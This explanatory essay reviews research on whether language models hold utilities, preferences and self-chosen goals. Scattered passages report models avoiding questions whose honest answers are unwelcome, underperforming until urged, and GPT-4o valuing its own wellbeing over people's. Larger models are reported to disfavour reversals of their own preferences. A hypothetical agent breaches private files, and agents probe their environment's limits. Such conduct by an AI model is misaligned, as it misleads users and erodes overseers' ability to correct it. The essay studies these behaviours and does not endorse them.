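Anyone can find the flood robot's value function by opening its code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such line of code. They learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and further training turns them into helpful assistants, but nobody writes down how much they should value one outcome compared with another. Researchers who want to know whether a language model maximises anything have to study what it chooses. (A "preference" here is only a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, with or without feelings.)

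### Fitting a value function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

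They then looked for numbers that would reproduce these frequencies. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one question to the next. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a kayak 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The gap of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the parrot 84 times in 100.

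These numbers predicted choices better as the models became more capable. The models' preferences also formed fewer cycles like that of the robot that kept paying to swap its van, boat and truck. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, compared with less than 1 per cent for the largest models. The value these models put on a gamble was also closer to the expected value of its outcomes.

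Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. There is good evidence that the larger models' answers contain a fairly consistent ranking of options, but a model can have such a ranking without acting on it. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would always do so.

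Their results on delayed rewards also fit badly with a single, unchanging value function. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent values each sum by dividing it by one plus the number of years it must wait. It takes $1,000 now over $1,500 next year, which it values at only $750. But it prefers $1,500 in six years to $1,000 in five, because it values them at $214 and $167. After five years it will prefer the $1,000, so it would abandon its own plan.

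### Choices with consequences

In Mazeika and colleagues' study, models chose between imaginary outcomes and never had to deal with the result. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers carry out what they chose. The models picked which of two questions to answer, which of two office tasks to start, or whether to do the short or long version of an exercise.

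The models chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetising words, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that, other things being equal, a model picks such a question only about 14 per cent of the time.

More capable models again made fewer circular choices. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of circular choices was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without these models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and to −0.25 for the office work, and the office work result could easily be chance.

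Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a model whose choices are affected by the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. This seems right, and it also shows a limit of *Utility Engineering*, which averages over both orders. Averaging would make a model that always answered "A" appear indifferent between all outcomes, even though its choices depended entirely on the order.

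### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A machine that maximises a value function should put more effort into a task when success will bring about something it values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among political policies and among numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. These utilities predicted 94 per cent of choices left out of the fitting.

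Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the prompts.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
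|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause or funds nothing | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models on improved their work, so they had not already been doing their best. They might not have believed in the sponsor, but their entries were worse when the cause was harmful, so they did respond to what winning would fund. That response may come from training against harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it prefers.

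Their result concerns effort, but preferences can matter in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on charitable donations and which requests they refused. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, preferences determined which work got done. A model that can choose between tasks may therefore pick the ones it prefers, even if it tries no harder at them.

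Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it read about that outcome. In larger models, the probe worked almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. These models' internal activity therefore contains information about utility, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that the model doesn't use this information when deciding how well to write.

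### The same odds in different words

A maximiser chooses based on probabilities and values, so it should make the same choice whether a doctor says that 400 of 600 patients will survive or that 200 will die. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models as advisers on high-stakes decisions and found that all seven responded to this kind of rewording, though some much more than others.

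Part of the disagreement could be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer each version three times in conversational wording. Two answers to the same version disagreed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, while an answer to the gain version disagreed with an answer to the loss version in 34.3 per cent.

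*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that varying answers need not be irrational. An agent might rank honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, yet sometimes make a mistake when it chooses. Such mistakes could explain the 7.1 per cent, but not most of the 34.3 per cent, because those answers changed with the wording.

Models are also inconsistent about prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable dollar value for each item could account for models' average judgements of offers, and concluded that it could not. In both this study and the one on advice, the models were judging on behalf of users, so the results are less direct evidence of what the models themselves prefer.

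*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' answers to general questions about morality, risk and fairness with their choices in more detailed versions of the same cases. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the answers and choices diverged substantially. Wang and colleagues object that the detailed cases were also hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement.

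These findings are compatible with the smooth rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because a model's average answer can be stable while each single answer depends on the wording. The single answer matters more to someone who relies on the machine. If a care robot hides a drug when a nurse mentions the risk of death, but keeps persuading when she mentions the chance of survival, it does not maximise one value function in any useful sense.

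### Whether models judge as utilitarians do

Even a perfectly consistent ranking could be based on duties or on one country's interests. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave 15 models utilitarian dilemmas adapted from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people. The scale separately scores willingness to help strangers as much as friends and willingness to harm some people to help a greater number. Separate scores make sense because someone can count everyone equally and still refuse to let a surgeon take a healthy patient's organs to save others. The models showed consistent moral preferences, but these matched neither ordinary people's views nor established moral theories.

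Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that models are utilitarians. They fitted utilities to models' choices between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. A utilitarian counts every life equally, so GPT-4o's choices look more like the bottom row of the flood robot's table, where the owner counts for three.

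A logarithmic curve fitted these choices. On such a curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10, whereas for a utilitarian it adds ten times as much. This is weaker evidence than the exchange rates, because Mazeika and colleagues infer the size of each gap in utility from how reliably the model picks the larger number. A model might distinguish 90 lives from 100 less reliably than 1 from 10 even if it gives every life equal weight.

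Models also change their moral judgements in groups. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of models discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds and became more willing than a single model to approve of breaking a moral norm for a better result. This happened with all six models tested. Human groups show a similar shift, but the explanations for it did not account for the shift in models. Some models may have become more impartial, while others may have changed how they judge when to act at all.

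A hospital might have several copies of a model check one another's decisions, hoping the group would be more careful. On this evidence, the group could be more likely than a single copy to approve a sacrifice. A utilitarian might welcome that if the discussion had corrected a mistake, but if the copies had only persuaded one another, their agreement would be no reason to trust the verdict more.

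In Wang and colleagues' experiment, all 20 models avoided some questions, including requests for ethical judgements, when they could answer something else. Dilemma tests require a verdict, so they may reveal little about how often a model would give one when it had a choice.

### Training a model on moral rewards

A designer who dislikes a model's moral tendencies can try to train in different ones. In their prisoner's-dilemma experiments, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used the sum of both players' payoffs as one reward, and also rewarded models for keeping to duties. The two delivery robots from Gauthier's argument show how these rewards can lead to different behaviour. A duty-based reward might penalise a robot for shirking after its partner has helped and otherwise be zero. If the partner shirked yesterday and will shirk again today, the robot scores zero whatever it does. A model rewarded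 for the sum of payoffs would learn to help even then.

Some of this training carried over to other games, but *MoralReason* (2025) doubts that this shows much, because the test games closely resembled the training game and the training took many steps. It also objects that the training rewarded only the model's actions, not its reasoning. A model could therefore have learned to choose "cooperate" in any two-player game without learning anything about other people's welfare. The criticism is fair, and an obvious next test would be a situation that doesn't look like a game.

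Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, built from profiles in United States census data. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to cases it was not trained on. They also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. For example, a model that strongly preferred curing a disease to owning a parrot would one day prefer the parrot. Larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their strong preferences. This finding bears on the finality argument, and it is one reason Mazeika and colleagues recommend interventions like the retraining.

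This is what the finality argument predicts, though the models only stated a preference and, as Mazeika and colleagues say, did nothing to resist being changed. The argument offers designers little reassurance or cause for alarm about today's models, because it is about an agent that decides whether to change its own goal, and retraining is done without the model deciding, as it was here.

### Agents with no task

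An agent here is a language model that a program prompts repeatedly, with tools that let it act between prompts. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents built on six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent's notes from the previous one.

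In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. An agent that used OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on a "negative pheromone" that repels ants instead of attracting them, and wrote a program to test it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

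AI agents do much less in an office setting. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or fairly old, folders of records modelled on public services, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. The records contained work that needed doing, including pending reviews and gaps in the data. The agents had up to 50 turns and prompts such as "Do what you want." Only the agent could change the folders, so no outside event could lead it to act. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these runs with others that had a vague instruction or a definite task.

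| | No task | "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | Write a summary of the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the records | 96.9% | 90% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task | 18.7% | 19% | 86.0% |

(The middle column leaves out one model that was no longer available.)

In 80.3 per cent of the runs without a task, the agent wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. In 32.4 per cent, it stated that it needed an instruction. The agents had no way to ask a user for one, so some of what was counted as inaction was sensible hesitation. Agents that produced something did not always do useful work. Apertus-8B was active in 90 per cent of its runs, but in just over half of them it wrote only boilerplate.

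More capable models seem to do more when they can choose what to do. Wang and colleagues gave their 20 models "free time" with a web browser and a command line, and the more capable ones used the tools more and covered more topics. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed hills, built towers, went bowling with the rock and drew constellations in cubes. One spelled out its name, then lost the ring in the sea and built a heart in its memory. Agents that had spent time on the island generally did better than newcomers at set tasks such as building a tall tower, although nobody had told them to practise.

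The island agents' workspace, however, contained a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Szeider's prompt similarly described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration". *TerraLingua* (2026) told agents in a shared simulated world that they had no set goal, then suggested some, including surviving, cooperating and fighting. An agent that explores after reading such a prompt may simply be following it.

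### Whether the agents chose their ends

Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human writing. Each model's consistency across runs supports this. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If each agent had weighed what was worth doing, one might expect the runs to vary more. When Wang and colleagues let their models write essays on any subject, another model classed 84 per cent of the 400 essays as "contemplative", and memory was the most common subject.

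People vary more than language models do when choosing their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions as a goal and then guessed its recipe. The people gradually explored and learned different recipes, although they earned nothing extra for doing so and did not know that a test was coming. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. Telling models to reason step by step, or to answer as the students in the original study would, helped only a little.

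An agent that wants as many successes as possible should brew the same potion 144 times. The repetitive models may therefore have been better maximisers than the people, with a narrower value function. The people presumably also wanted to learn, or to avoid boredom. Concerns like these guided Kate, Schmidtz's teenager, when she had to settle on a career.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training explains everything, and they call some of the models' preferences emergent. Companies want models that will do tedious work, so they are unlikely to have trained a dislike of it on purpose, and they did not obviously train models to avoid office work in real estate either. But the model did not necessarily choose a preference just because nobody intended it. The preference could be an accidental by-product of training, as a child may pick up a parent's accent without either deciding on it. Wang and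 colleagues could not compare their models with versions from before assistant training, so they cannot say at which stage the preferences arose.

The untasked agents did choose goals in one sense, since nobody told the o3 agent to study ants. But in the terms set out at the start, they seem to have chosen goals by a fixed standard, roughly "explore something interesting". *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly says that its own agent, which sets itself tasks, only appears to choose its own goals, since its program and prompt limit what it can aim at.

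To show that an agent had chosen a final goal, an experiment would have to record the agent changing the standard. For example, the agent might start out exploring for its own sake, conclude for some reason that this was not worth doing, and adopt another purpose. It would then have to keep that purpose in later sessions, even under a prompt that favoured exploring. None of these experiments tested for that. The agent that built a heart after losing its ring replaced one project with another, and both fitted the instruction to be curious.

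Research on models' internal workings has not settled the question either. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found a small set of components that encode the next step of a task, such as one stage in sorting a list. Transferring this encoding could make the model carry out the same step in a different programming language. So a model can represent what it is about to do separately from the words it uses to do it. But these were steps towards a goal that someone had given it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent finding its way across a grid to a set destination. They note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

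### Exceeding a task and choosing a goal

An agent can break its instructions while still pursuing the goal it was given, though people sometimes take the breach as proof that it has goals of its own. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarise the budget, and the agent gets into a colleague's private files to find a missing figure. It has exceeded its authority, but everything it did served the manager's goal. By contrast, the o3 agent that studied ants picked its own project without breaking any rule.

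Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested the limits of their environment in only 0.7 per cent of turns, mostly when reasoning about software they were not allowed to load. Agents did this 0.34 times per run when they had records to read, compared with 0.87 times in an almost empty folder. Even a much higher rate would show little about final goals, because an agent can look for a way round an obstacle no matter who set its goal.

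Many designers allow self-direction within limits. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It picks its own jobs from routines for checking and improving the system, but it may not publish anything, spend money or make destructive changes. People chose the purpose of its jobs and the actions it is forbidden to take.

Other designers discourage agents from having their own goals at all. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of long-running agents, reports that its underlying software came with a default prompt that included the line "You have no independent goals" and forbade the agent to seek power or preserve itself. The software also encouraged the agent to stay silent when idle. The agents in the study seldom started anything themselves, which may reflect those instructions as much as any lack of ability.

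Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the true universal ethics, if there is one. This leaves Claude more room to revise its moral opinions, although Anthropic chose the aim it pursues in doing so.

Some buyers want even less initiative. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used their test to choose an assistant to advise on admissions, and picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive of the ten models. Without a task, this model stated that it needed an instruction and wrote few files, none of which contradicted the records.
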